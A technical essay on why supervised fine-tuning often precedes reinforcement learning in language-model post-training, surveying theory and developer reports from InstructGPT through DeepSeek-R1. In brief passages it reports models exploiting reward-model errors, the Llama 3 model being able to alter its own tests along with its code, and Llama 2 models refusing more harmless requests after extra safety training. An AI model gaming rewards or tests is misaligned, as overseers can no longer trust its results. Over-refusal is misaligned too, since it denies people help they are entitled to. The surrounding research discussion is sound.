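$V(x)$ is the model's average reward on prompt $x$, $L$ is the length of the answers, $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters, and $\mathrm{std}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own answers. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of eight, the bound falls by a factor of four. The average reward does not appear in the bound, so a model learns as little when its answers are all equally mediocre as when they are all equally bad. A similar bound holds for PPO. In a simplified linear model, the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as $1/\mathrm{std}^2$, while SFT needs only about $\log(1/\mathrm{std})$.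 At a standard deviation of 0.01, these expressions equal 10,000 and 4.6, ignoring constants.

More samples would not fix this, because the theorem concerns the exact gradient, not an estimate of it. To check, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the gradient exactly. When the model had not seen an example's correct label as an option in pretraining, reinforcement learning still failed to learn that example in any reasonable time, whereas SFT learned it quickly.

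On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about passages of text, the small model T5-base reached a training reward of 0.10 with reinforcement learning alone and 0.54 with SFT first. Raising the learning rate, sampling more randomly and adding an entropy bonus all failed to improve on 0.10. SFT on 1% of the labelled inputs, for 40% of the training steps, was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT. These experiments used models from 2019 and 2020 and no reward learned from human feedback, so 1% is a poor guide to how much data a chat model needs. But the result fits the idea that SFT only has to create some variation in reward before reinforcement learning can improve the model.

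In a later paper, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to preference rewards. They point out that a reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks answers. Scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 rank three answers exactly as 1, 2 and 3 do, but with a ten-thousandth of the variance. They prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the model being trained is likely to produce. In their experiments, a perfectly accurate reward model with compressed scores raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones with more variance. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would spread those compressed scores back out but also amplify any noise in them by the same factor.

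The variance of the reward depends on the language model as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues found that which of four public reward models worked best depended on the starting model. So with a preference reward, the starting model's likely answers have to differ in ways the reward model can detect, but they don't have to reach some threshold of correctness.

### The scorer must be able to read the answer

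Suppose a script grades each response by its last number. Asked for the sum of the primes below 20, a base model might correctly write 77, then continue as a textbook would with an exercise on the primes below 30, and end on 129. The script would return 0 because it grades 129 instead of 77.

Such formatting failures compound failures to solve the problem. If a model solves 40% of problems but presents only one solution in twenty readably, its measured success rate is 2%, and 85% of groups of eight answers have no contrast in reward. If all its answers were readable, under 2% of groups would lack contrast. A short SFT stage can therefore bring a large gain without teaching any mathematics. In the NarrativeQA experiments, too, the pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering the question.

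A reward model scores any output, even a list of further exercises, but that score may mean little because the model's training pairs probably contained few answers like that. Still, formatting alone is a weak argument for a long SFT stage, since a few examples in the prompt or a more tolerant answer-checking script may solve the same problem. DeepSeek also trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model.

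### The reward model must suit the model it scores

Razin and colleagues also measured how much a reward model's accuracy depends on the source of the answers it was trained on. They fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on example answers, then trained several reward models on comparisons judged by a stronger reward model instead of humans.

| Source of the training pairs | Accuracy on the starting model's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
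|---|---|---|
| Starting model, for every prompt | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Other models, for every prompt | 58.7% | 76.2% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the reward model that scored better on other models' answers had only about half the accuracy above chance where reinforcement learning would use it. This favours doing SFT first, then collecting comparisons between the SFT model's answers, then running reinforcement learning. A developer who later improves the SFT stage may therefore need new comparisons.

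### The starting model is also the reference

The optimum of the KL-penalised objective weights the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so an answer that starts out rare may have to stay rare. Suppose a base model gives a good explanation of the moon landing 0.1% of the time and otherwise rambles, and the good answer's reward is 2 points higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of the good answer rise by a factor of $e^4$, about 55, so even perfect optimisation raises its probability to only 5%. If SFT first raises the probability to 20% and the SFT model becomes the reference, the same reward and penalty raise it to 93%.

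Lowering $\beta$ to 0.21 would also get the base model to 93%, but a weaker penalty makes it easier for the model to exploit errors in the reward model. If the developer drops the penalty, this reason for SFT no longer applies.

### Coverage

Theorists call the probability a starting model gives to good answers its coverage. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure coverage by the largest factor by which the penalised optimum raises any answer's probability. In the moon example, that factor is 52 for the base model and 4.7 after SFT. They prove that any algorithm in their framework must draw at least roughly that many samples, up to a ceiling set by the reward range and $\beta$. This bound applies to computation, not labels, because an algorithm that deliberately seeks out unusual answers can learn from few scored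 ones but must still draw the samples. With ordinary methods such as online DPO, which repeats DPO on fresh samples, poor coverage can also increase the number of labels needed.

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) study verifiable rewards using a simplified model with fixed internal features and exactly one correct answer per prompt. If the starting model gives that answer probability $\alpha$, the number of reward checks needed grows with $1/\alpha$. For prompts on which the model is no better than random, this number grows exponentially with the length of the answer in the worst case. With ten options per token and a 20-token answer, this is on the order of $10^{20}$ checks. A reward that confirms each token as the model writes it reduces this to the order of 200.

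Their result on the supervised stage is less encouraging for the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. In the worst case, raising performance on the hardest prompts above chance takes about as many examples as solving them without reinforcement learning. This worst case evidently doesn't always occur in practice, since training on 100 examples in Qu's experiment left much room for improvement and enabled GRPO to achieve it.

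Coverage can also improve during training. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse repeated rounds of DPO in which each round uses fresh answers from the latest model. Once a batch exceeds a size set by the starting model's coverage $C$, each round makes the next one more informative. Reaching error $\varepsilon$ takes about $C \log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons, while a method restricted to the starting model's answers needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$. For an error of 0.01, that is $4.6C$ against $10{,}000C$. Both numbers grow in proportion to $C$, so a poor starting model still needs more comparisons. But the large saving from fresh answers weakens the case for perfecting a model with SFT before collecting any preferences on it.

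A model with a lower SFT loss does not necessarily have better coverage. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) define a coverage profile as the share of answers from the target distribution to which the model gives at most 1/N of their target probability. They prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. When they trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence from the data kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse. A developer who picks the SFT checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore miss a better starting model for reinforcement learning.

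### Why not simply do more SFT?

If demonstrations improve coverage, a developer could keep adding them until reinforcement learning brought no further improvement. Human comparisons could also train the model directly, without a reward model. In principle, a reward model adds no information beyond what is in the comparisons. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that under ideal conditions, training directly on comparisons and reinforcement learning with a reward model produce the same model, provided that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of reward functions.

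Their experiments gave a different result. They trained Pythia models to summarise posts, starting from the same SFT checkpoint and using the same human comparisons and DPO loss. They trained one version directly on the comparisons. For the other, they trained a reward model on the comparisons, sampled 25 new summaries per prompt, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a training pair. The second version's win rate was higher by a roughly constant 10 to 12 points, whatever fraction of the comparisons they used.

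Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimisation easier. The explanation that held up best is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple rule for judging takes fewer comparisons to learn, and reinforcement learning then searches only among models that do well by some simple rule, while direct training has to search among all models. If this is right, the advantage of reinforcement learning should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and they checked two such cases. For two-word summaries, reinforcement learning gained about one point. It gained nothing when the reward was word overlap with a particular reference summary, which a judge can only measure by memorising that summary.

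This evidence comes from one task and small models, and every run began from an SFT checkpoint, so it doesn't show what happens when SFT is skipped. It does suggest that SFT may only need to make the model good enough for a reward model to guide further improvement, since specifying good writing entirely through demonstrations is expensive.

### The case against SFT first

Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of the example answers lowers the total probability of all other answers. Suppose a base model uses some unusual method on 1% of its attempts, and only that method works on a class of hard problems. The demonstrations all use a more common method, and SFT cuts the unusual method's share to 0.01%. The proportion of groups of eight attempts that contain the unusual method then falls from 7.7% to 0.08%, or about one group in 1,250. With few demonstrations, this loss can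 happen by chance. If 1% of good answers use the method, a set of 50 examples has a 61% chance of containing none of them, and a model that fitted such a set exactly would give the method zero probability. Chen and colleagues use a toy case of this kind.

The KL penalty then makes it hard for RL to recover good answers that SFT has made very unlikely. With the earlier reward gap of 2 points and $\beta = 0.5$, an answer that starts at 1% probability can reach 36% at the optimum, but one that starts at 0.01% can reach only 0.5%. Staying close to the reference model helps when SFT has added good answers.

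A model with a better average score can even have less to learn from. In the earlier pass@k example, model A has a 20% chance on every problem, so 83% of its groups contain both right and wrong answers. Model B is always right on four problems and never on the other six, so none of its groups do. The vanishing-gradient theorem also applies here, since a model that always gives the same answer has no variation in reward. Razin and colleagues doubted in 2023 that language models often become so deterministic, but the argument doesn't depend on this extreme case.

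If the reward is learned from human preferences, narrowing the SFT model's outputs may also make the reward model worse. When the SFT model's explanations of the moon landing are nearly identical, for example, labellers are choosing between trivial differences, and the reward model learns largely from noise.

Some evidence shows that SFT can leave reinforcement learning with little to add, though not necessarily for this reason. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies and questions that combine memorised facts with facts in the prompt. SFT on the combined task gave 90% accuracy on familiar types of question but 18% on questions about relations absent from the training questions. GRPO with a 0/1 reward then added almost nothing. A model that had learned the two component skills separately started at 35% on the familiar questions,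 improved greatly with GRPO, and ended well ahead on the unfamiliar relations. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to memorisation. On that explanation, the result is a reason to use SFT on the component skills rather than on the target task itself.

Qu's results suggest the opposite, since all three models reached a better final score with 300 supervised examples of the combined task than with 100. But each of those problems has only one correct sequence of steps, so SFT had no useful variety to remove. The harm may also be avoidable. Jiang and colleagues describe GEM, a version of SFT with an entropy term meant to preserve variety.

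### Where the predictions differ

Both arguments allow that SFT helps a model that never earns a reward. They disagree about what happens once it sometimes does.

| Test | If SFT mainly supplies a signal | If SFT also removes useful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the amount of SFT before the same reinforcement learning | The final score rises and levels off | The final score rises, peaks and falls |
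| Start from two checkpoints with equal pass@1 but different pass@64 | They finish about level | The one with higher pass@64 finishes ahead |
| Add SFT to a base model that already solves 20% of each problem type | Little changes | Pass@k at large k ends lower than without SFT |
| Replace outside demonstrations with the model's own correct answers, at equal pass@1 | Little changes | The model trained on its own answers finishes ahead |

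A fair test needs a long run of reinforcement learning. An SFT model starts ahead, so a short run would favour it even if the base model would overtake it later. Most of the tests in the table use pass@k, so they suit verifiable rewards. For preference rewards, a developer could run a test by replacing the SFT model with a better one and keeping the old reward model. If the match between starting model and reward model matters as much as the accuracy figures suggest, the better starting model could end up with worse answers than the original. Retraining the reward model on comparisons of the new model's answers should then reverse the result.

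## What developers reported about training chat models, 2022 to 2024

The companies that built the first widely used chat models published reports describing training recipes that produced models good enough to release. They were not trying to test these arguments, and their reports rarely include a run with one stage left out. The reports are still useful because nearly all of this training used preference rewards on the wide range of requests people send to chatbots, where theory and small experiments are least reliable.

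### InstructGPT and FeedME

OpenAI trained InstructGPT by running SFT on answers that labellers wrote, training a reward model on labellers' rankings, and then running PPO against that reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for the first step, 33,000 for the second and 31,000 for the third. Customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so labellers wrote the earliest prompts. OpenAI trained a first model on demonstrations alone and let customers try it. Those customers' requests made up most of the final dataset.

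Ouyang and colleagues ran SFT for 16 passes over the demonstrations. The model was overfitting after the first pass, as measured by the loss on held-out examples, but its reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving with more passes, so they chose the SFT model by its reward-model score. This fits the earlier finding that the SFT loss is a poor guide to a good starting model, although they were rating the SFT model's own answers, not its answers after PPO training.

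Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of older language tasks rewritten as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred the FLAN model to the SFT model 30% of the time and the T0 model 27% of the time, although the SFT model was trained on only 13,000 purpose-written demonstrations. The test favoured the demonstrations, because its prompts came from the same service as most of the training prompts. Classification and question answering, which the public collections cover well, made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

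OpenAI then used a different method for the updated InstructGPT models that it offered to customers. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrects the common belief that text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 had gone through RLHF. OpenAI called the actual method FeedME. It was SFT on human demonstrations and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Only the next model, text-davinci-003, used PPO against a reward model, according to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*

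FeedME is close to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with people scoring the answers. But it keeps answers that reach a fixed score, which favours easy prompts, whereas best-of-N keeps one answer to every prompt. The answers also didn't come from the model being trained. Jan Leike of OpenAI said they came from a mix of previously trained models, with few or no answers from base models.

This makes the behaviour of text-davinci-002 hard to interpret. The post's author had spent months attributing its oddly uniform answers to RLHF. If some of the earlier models had been through RLHF, SFT on their answers could have made text-davinci-002's answers uniform too, but OpenAI did not say how it had trained those models. Commenters suggested comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 to separate the effects of fine-tuning and RLHF, but nobody outside OpenAI could attribute a difference to the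 algorithm without knowing what data each model was trained on.

### Anthropic's two starting methods

Anthropic trained its first assistant without demonstrations. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) started with a 52-billion-parameter base model and a prompt containing sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They then used context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. They considered this closer to prompting than to a supervised stage. In their view, the only essential steps were collecting human feedback, training a preference model (their name for a reward model) and RLHF.

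A prompted model was good enough to start collecting comparisons, and better models then took over:

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 |
| Best-of-N from that model, usually with N = 16 | 52,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 |

The second row involved no fine-tuning. Crowdworkers compared answers that the preference model had ranked highly, so the new data covered better answers than the starting model usually gave. The process was slow, so Anthropic raised the crowdworkers' pay to compensate for the waiting.

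Crowdworkers judged the models from the weekly updates to be significantly better. Part of this gain could be explained by the quality of the crowdworkers, which probably also improved during the project, but Bai and colleagues ran a further experiment with the dataset size and training settings held fixed. This experiment, one of the few controlled ones in this literature, supports collecting fresh comparisons on the current model. It didn't test whether demonstrations would have been a better start than a prompt. Crowdworkers also preferred the final model's answers to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn against reading much into that figure, but it suggests that a model can outperform the people who might have written its demonstrations without having learned from them.

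Later that year, Anthropic did add a supervised stage, for a different purpose. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train, without human labels of harm, an assistant that declined harmful requests and explained why. They began with a model that had been trained with RLHF only to be helpful, and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People wrote roughly a quarter of these prompts, and a language model generated the rest. In one example, the user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model is then told to criticise its answer under one of 16 written principles, and then to rewrite it. The rewritten answer advises against hacking as an invasion of privacy.

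They repeated the critique and revision four times for each of 182,831 prompts, which gave about 730,000 revised answers. They then fine-tuned a base model on all of these and on about 270,000 ordinary answers from the helpful model, which were included to keep it useful. In the second stage, an AI model compared pairs of answers for harmlessness. A preference model trained on those judgements and on human judgements of helpfulness supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

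Bai and colleagues used the supervised stage to shift the model's distribution of answers, so that reinforcement learning would need less exploration and less time. This applies the coverage argument to answers that politely explain an objection. They also used the fine-tuned model to generate the answer pairs for the preference model. They suspected this would help because the preference model would then be trained on answers like those it had to score, at least early in reinforcement learning.

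The supervised stage alone made the model more helpful and more harmless than the base model. The fine-tuned model was also more harmless than the helpful-only RLHF model, but less harmless than the model trained by RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was less helpful than both RLHF models. Reinforcement learning then made it significantly more harmless, so the supervised stage had produced part of the improvement, as intended. Every constitutional run of reinforcement learning began from the fine-tuned model, so the results don't show how much longer training would have taken without the supervised stage.

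The RLHF models used for comparison started directly from base models. Bai and colleagues had stopped using context distillation because it helped little compared with reinforcement learning. Anthropic thus dropped one early stage and added another in the same paper. One possible explanation is that a large base model already gives helpful answers often enough for reinforcement learning to reward them, but gives thoughtful refusals much less often. The paper doesn't test this, and the two kinds of model it compares differ in both their starting point and the source of their harmlessness labels.

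### Llama 2: bootstrap data and demonstrations

Meta published the most detailed account of the period, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which describes turning base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters into the Llama 2-Chat models. Many of the team initially favoured demonstrations and considered reinforcement learning unstable. The team ultimately collected 27,540 demonstrations and 1.4 million human comparisons.

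Llama 2's developers began SFT with a public collection of instructions and answers, but found that much third-party data lacked variety and quality, especially for conversation. They set aside millions of these examples and trained on several thousand better ones from their own annotators. They report that this notably improved results, but give no figure. OpenAI had a similar experience with the public datasets FLAN and T0.

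Llama 2's developers stopped collecting demonstrations after comparing 180 of the annotators' answers with the model's. The model's answers were often about as good, so collecting preference comparisons seemed more useful. For safety, they switched even sooner, after a few thousand demonstrations, when the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting money, but it measures only the SFT model. To find the best starting model for reinforcement learning, a developer would need to know whether 10,000 more or fewer demonstrations changed the result of the later stages.

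Touvron and colleagues expected comparisons to achieve more than SFT because SFT depends on how well annotators write. Annotators' writing skill varies a lot, so the model learns from their worst answers along with their best, and the most skilled annotators set an upper limit. People can judge answers that they couldn't have written, so comparisons can take the model past that limit. The argument resembles Swamy and colleagues' explanation that judging is easier than writing. As evidence, Touvron and colleagues show that low-scoring answers gradually disappeared over successive versions. However, the scores came from a reward model, and training against a reward should raise them whether or not the argument is right.

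Meta also started training its reward models on public data while its annotators produced new comparisons every week. The public set had about 1.5 million comparisons, more than two thirds of them from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Meta kept the public comparisons in the training mixture, unlike the public demonstrations. They did no visible harm, and Touvron and colleagues hoped they would make it harder for the chat model to exploit weaknesses in the reward.

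Public comparisons alone would probably have been a poor guide, as the accuracy of four judges on Meta's own helpfulness comparisons suggests:

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model | 52.8% |
| Open Assistant's public reward model | 53.8% |
| GPT-4, prompted to choose the better answer | 58.6% |
| Meta's helpfulness reward model | 63.2% |

The two public models did barely better than guessing. They were also built on different base models, so the gap doesn't measure the value of Meta's data precisely. But it matches the finding that reward models are less accurate on answers from models outside their training data. Meta's model agreed with annotators 81% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but only 55% of the time when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure.

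Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because a helpful answer can be unsafe. It built both from chat model checkpoints so that they would have the same knowledge as the chat model. Without that knowledge, a reward model might give made-up facts high scores. Before training each new version of the chat model, Meta collected comparisons of the latest version's answers to keep the reward models accurate on the answers they would have to score.

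### Llama 2: five versions

After supervised fine-tuning, Meta produced five versions of Llama 2-Chat, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Through V4, it used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the most recent model generated answers and the best available reward model scored them. After V4, Meta applied PPO to the model that rejection sampling had produced, before sampling again.

Touvron and colleagues distinguish rejection sampling from PPO by breadth and depth. Rejection sampling has more breadth because it tries many answers to each prompt, while their PPO tries one. PPO has more depth because later answers come from a model that has already learned from earlier ones, whereas rejection sampling draws the whole dataset before any training. With a budget of 32,000 answers, for example, rejection sampling might draw 32 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, all from the same model, while PPO with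 batches of 500 would update the model 64 times. Repeating rejection sampling in rounds adds depth, and Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the two methods more similar.

The developers drew up to 100 answers per prompt and plotted the best and median rewards. As the number of answers grew, the median stayed level while the best kept rising. They interpret the gap as the potential gain from rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on the best answer. If the rewards for a prompt followed a normal distribution, the gap would average 1.5 standard deviations with 10 answers, 2.0 with 30 and 2.5 with 100, so each further half standard deviation would require about three times as many answers. Fine-tuning may not achieve the full gain, because the model fits the chosen answers imperfectly and the reward model makes mistakes.

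The variety of the samples depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities, and a higher temperature makes them more even. For example, probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for three possible tokens become about 0.62, 0.24 and 0.14 at a temperature of 1.3. Touvron and colleagues found that the best temperature changed as training progressed. For an RLHF model and 10 to 100 answers per prompt, it was between 1.2 and 1.3. A developer who kept the temperature that suited the SFT model would get answers that were too similar and would underestimate what selection could still achieve.

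This is what one would expect if training on selected answers concentrates the model's probabilities. When Touvron and colleagues sampled 25 answers to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts, later versions of the model gave increasingly uniform answers to the factual prompts, even at higher temperatures, but kept more variety on the creative ones. Uniform answers to a question about a country's capital do no harm, but ten prompts of each kind are too few to show that the model kept its variety wherever users would want it.

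Meta sampled only from the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller ones on its answers. Because the smaller models were not learning from the best of their own answers, their first training step was no longer a policy gradient step. They were also not limited by their own coverage, so a 7-billion-parameter model could learn from an answer it would never have produced. But it had the usual weakness of imitation, since it trained on text unlike its own. Touvron and colleagues left the effect of this distillation for future work.

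The PPO stage was fairly short, at 200 to 400 iterations of 512 answers each, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 answers in total. For the largest model, an iteration took about 330 seconds, so the stage lasted about 18 to 37 hours. A KL penalty kept the model near its starting point. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was marked as risky or the answer scored below a safety threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

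Meta also used supervised steps to add specific behaviours between rounds. Its first RLHF models tended to forget standing instructions, such as to act as Napoleon, after a few turns. After V3, Meta attached the instruction to every user message, sampled answers, and then trained the model on those answers with the instruction left only at the start of the conversation. For safety, it sampled answers with an added instruction to be a responsible assistant and trained the model to give the same answers without that instruction. This sometimes made good answers vague, so Meta kept the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original. This safety method is context distillation, which Anthropic had used as a starting point, with Meta's reward-model filter added.

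At the end of training, human raters preferred Llama 2-Chat 70B to ChatGPT on 36% of about 4,000 prompts, rated the two equal on 31.5%, and preferred ChatGPT on the remaining 32.5%. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks. During development, Meta first used its own reward models to choose between candidate models. It checked for over-optimisation with another reward model trained on public comparisons and saw no divergence between the scores, but human raters evaluated only the major versions.

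### How V3 got worse at rhyming

Up to V3, Meta trained each version only on answers sampled from the version before. Overall quality kept improving, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing poems that rhymed. Touvron and colleagues noticed this by reading outputs. They then added the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training data. They report that this improved performance considerably and dealt with the problem, but they published no figures.

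They suggest forgetting as the cause but had not investigated it. Forgetting usually means that new training overwrites what a network learned before. However, in a remark about temperature, they say that every new RLHF version started again from the base model, which points to a somewhat different explanation. If so, V3 had no earlier chat training to overwrite. It could learn what V1 and V2 had learned only from V2's selected answers, and if few of those were rhyming poems, V3 had few examples to learn from.

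That shortage could arise in two ways. If rhyme did not affect the reward model's scores, the share of rhyming poems would drift by chance, especially when the data contains few poems. If the reward model scored unrhymed poems slightly higher, the share would fall in every round. Keeping old answers would help in both cases, because V1's data would still supply rhyming poems even if V2 wrote almost none.

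Meta's reuse of earlier high-scoring answers resembles the theoretical result that mixing in other data stops repeated selection from collapsing. In the theoretical example, half of the data was unselected answers from the starting model, which lowers the reward. Meta reused only high-scoring answers, so it lost less reward. Reusing old answers is a reasonable precaution for any developer who runs several rounds, because the answers already exist. But V4's results are weak evidence about what caused the original problem, because V4 also had new comparisons and probably a better reward model, and the larger dataset might have helped by itself.

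### Llama 3: six rounds without PPO

A year later Meta used a different method for models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of the same steps. Annotators compared answers from the latest models and sometimes edited the better one to improve it. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and used it to select the best of 10 to 30 answers per prompt. It fine-tuned the pretrained model on the selected answers and other data, then applied DPO using mainly the most recent comparisons.

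| | Llama 2-Chat | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Five | Six |
| Reward model built from | A chat model | The pretrained model |
| Source of sampled answers | Latest 70B chat model | Usually the best model of the previous round, or the best for a particular skill |
| Training on preferences after SFT | Rejection sampling alone through V4, then PPO as well | DPO in every round |
| Final step | PPO | Averaging the parameters of several trained models |

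Each round's SFT started again from the pretrained model, so progress carried over only through the training data. From the second round on, many of the example answers came from a model that had already been through DPO. SFT therefore passed on the results of earlier preference training, rather than preparing a model for its first.

Meta tried on-policy methods such as PPO but chose DPO because it needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially on tests of following precise instructions such as IFEval. Meta's report gives no scores for this comparison, and the finding conflicts with several comparisons mentioned by Lambert, in which DPO did slightly worse than reinforcement learning. Conditions were unusually good for DPO, since the preference data came from recent models and a strong SFT stage came first. Meta also may not have tuned PPO as carefully at 405 billion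 parameters, where each attempt would have been very expensive. The result is therefore better evidence about what was practical for Meta in 2024 than about which algorithm produces the better model.

Meta also modified DPO. It added the SFT loss on the preferred answers, with a weight of 0.2, to keep those answers from becoming less likely. It also excluded formatting tokens from the DPO loss, because they appear in both the preferred and rejected answers and the loss would push their probabilities up and down at once. Before Meta excluded these tokens, the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly.

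In Meta's early experiments, training the 405B model on code it had generated didn't help and sometimes made it worse, while the 8B and 70B models improved a lot when trained on data from a larger model. Theory predicts roughly the 405B result for a model trained on its own unselected answers, although the report doesn't specify what filtering those experiments used. Meta then automatically checked the model's programs for errors and ran them against tests the model had also written. Meta returned failed programs to the model with the error messages, and added only those that eventually passed every check to the training data. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a verifiable reward, but the reward is less reliable than checking against a known answer because the model could change its tests as well as its code.

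Most answers about code mix explanation with fragments that can't run. Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to score these answers, with one point for correctness and one for style, and at first kept only those that earned both. Benchmark results fell, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate number of hard prompts, as a fixed pass mark does wherever difficulty varies. Meta fixed this by revising answers to the hardest prompts until they passed.

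Meta also had to correct for the reward model's preferences. In early rounds the data contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, and Meta wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. Each round trained on the previous round's answers, so uncorrected patterns like these could have grown stronger each time. Meta scored each example with the reward model and also asked Llama 3 to rate it. The two scores often disagreed, so Meta kept an example if either score was high.

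For languages other than English, Meta at first varied the sampling temperature between 0.2 and 1, but high settings sometimes made answers switch language partway through. In the final round it used 0.6, half the temperature that had worked best for Llama 2's RLHF models. Filtering by reward can't make up for a temperature that breaks too many answers, so the best value depends on the model and the task.

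In one case, SFT on short texts alone badly weakened the model's ability to use very long documents. Replacing just 0.1% of the data with long examples gave the best balance between performance on short and long texts. DPO then used only short texts without harming the long-document ability, provided the SFT model was already good at it. The developers suggested this was because DPO took fewer training steps. A longer stage of reinforcement learning might weaken the ability.

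### What the reports leave untested

Comparing companies can't show how many demonstrations a model needs, because their base models, annotators and reward data all differed. Anthropic's first assistant used no demonstrations, InstructGPT used about 13,000 and Llama 2-Chat used 27,540. Ouyang and colleagues tried different starting models for PPO, but neither Meta report shows the same reinforcement learning or DPO applied after different amounts of SFT.

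Progress between rounds is equally hard to attribute to any one change. Each new version of Llama 2-Chat used more comparisons, a retrained reward model and more prompts, and V4 also trained on answers from earlier versions. Meta used PPO only after several rounds of rejection sampling, so a gain from PPO doesn't show what it would have achieved directly from the SFT model, or whether another round of rejection sampling with the same compute would have done as well.

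In a controlled experiment, Meta trained six versions of Llama 2 on between 0% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples, while keeping the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples. With more safety data, average safety scores rose and helpfulness scores stayed level, but the models also refused more harmless requests that looked dangerous. The scores came from Meta's own reward models, but only the amount of safety data varied, so it clearly caused the changes. None of these reports includes a similar experiment on the number of demonstrations, the number of rejection-sampling rounds or the order of the stages. Meta changed its recipe again for Llama 4.

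## What developers reported about the order of training, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes two models built on DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. R1 went through SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT again and reinforcement learning again, and DeepSeek published test scores after each stage.

### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning without SFT

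DeepSeek skipped SFT for R1-Zero because it suspected that human solutions would limit what the model could discover. Written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to them. R1-Zero received only a fixed prompt asking for reasoning inside one pair of markers and an answer inside another. DeepSeek used two verifiable rewards of equal weight, one for correct answers to mathematics, code and logic problems and one for following the format. It avoided reward models here because it had seen language models exploit them in long runs.

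Training lasted 10,400 steps. GRPO used 16 answers to each of 32 problems per step, or about 5.3 million answers in total. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

If the base model's starting success rate of 15.6% held for every training problem, only about 7% of groups of 16 answers would contain no correct one, leaving plenty of correct answers to learn from. Its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages held many answers written by OpenAI's models. So although R1-Zero skipped SFT, its base model had already been trained on many worked solutions. The result shows that a strong base model can do without SFT when a program can check the answers. It provides little evidence about weaker base models or preference rewards.

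The KL penalty did not keep R1-Zero close to the base model, because the coefficient was only 0.001 and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. The penalty could slow the drift within each 400 steps but did not limit the total drift, so a good answer that was rare in the base model could become common.

R1-Zero's faults were mostly in things the reward didn't measure. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It met all the requirements in only 46.6% of the prompts in IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers to everyday requests, it won 24.7% of comparisons.

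### R1: two rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning

DeepSeek made R1's first training examples, or "cold-start data", from R1-Zero's answers. It gathered thousands of reasoning problems, sampled several answers to each, and kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational, first-person style. A language model then rewrote more of it in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says its main motive was to give users a better experience. R1-Zero had already shown that reinforcement learning could start without such examples.

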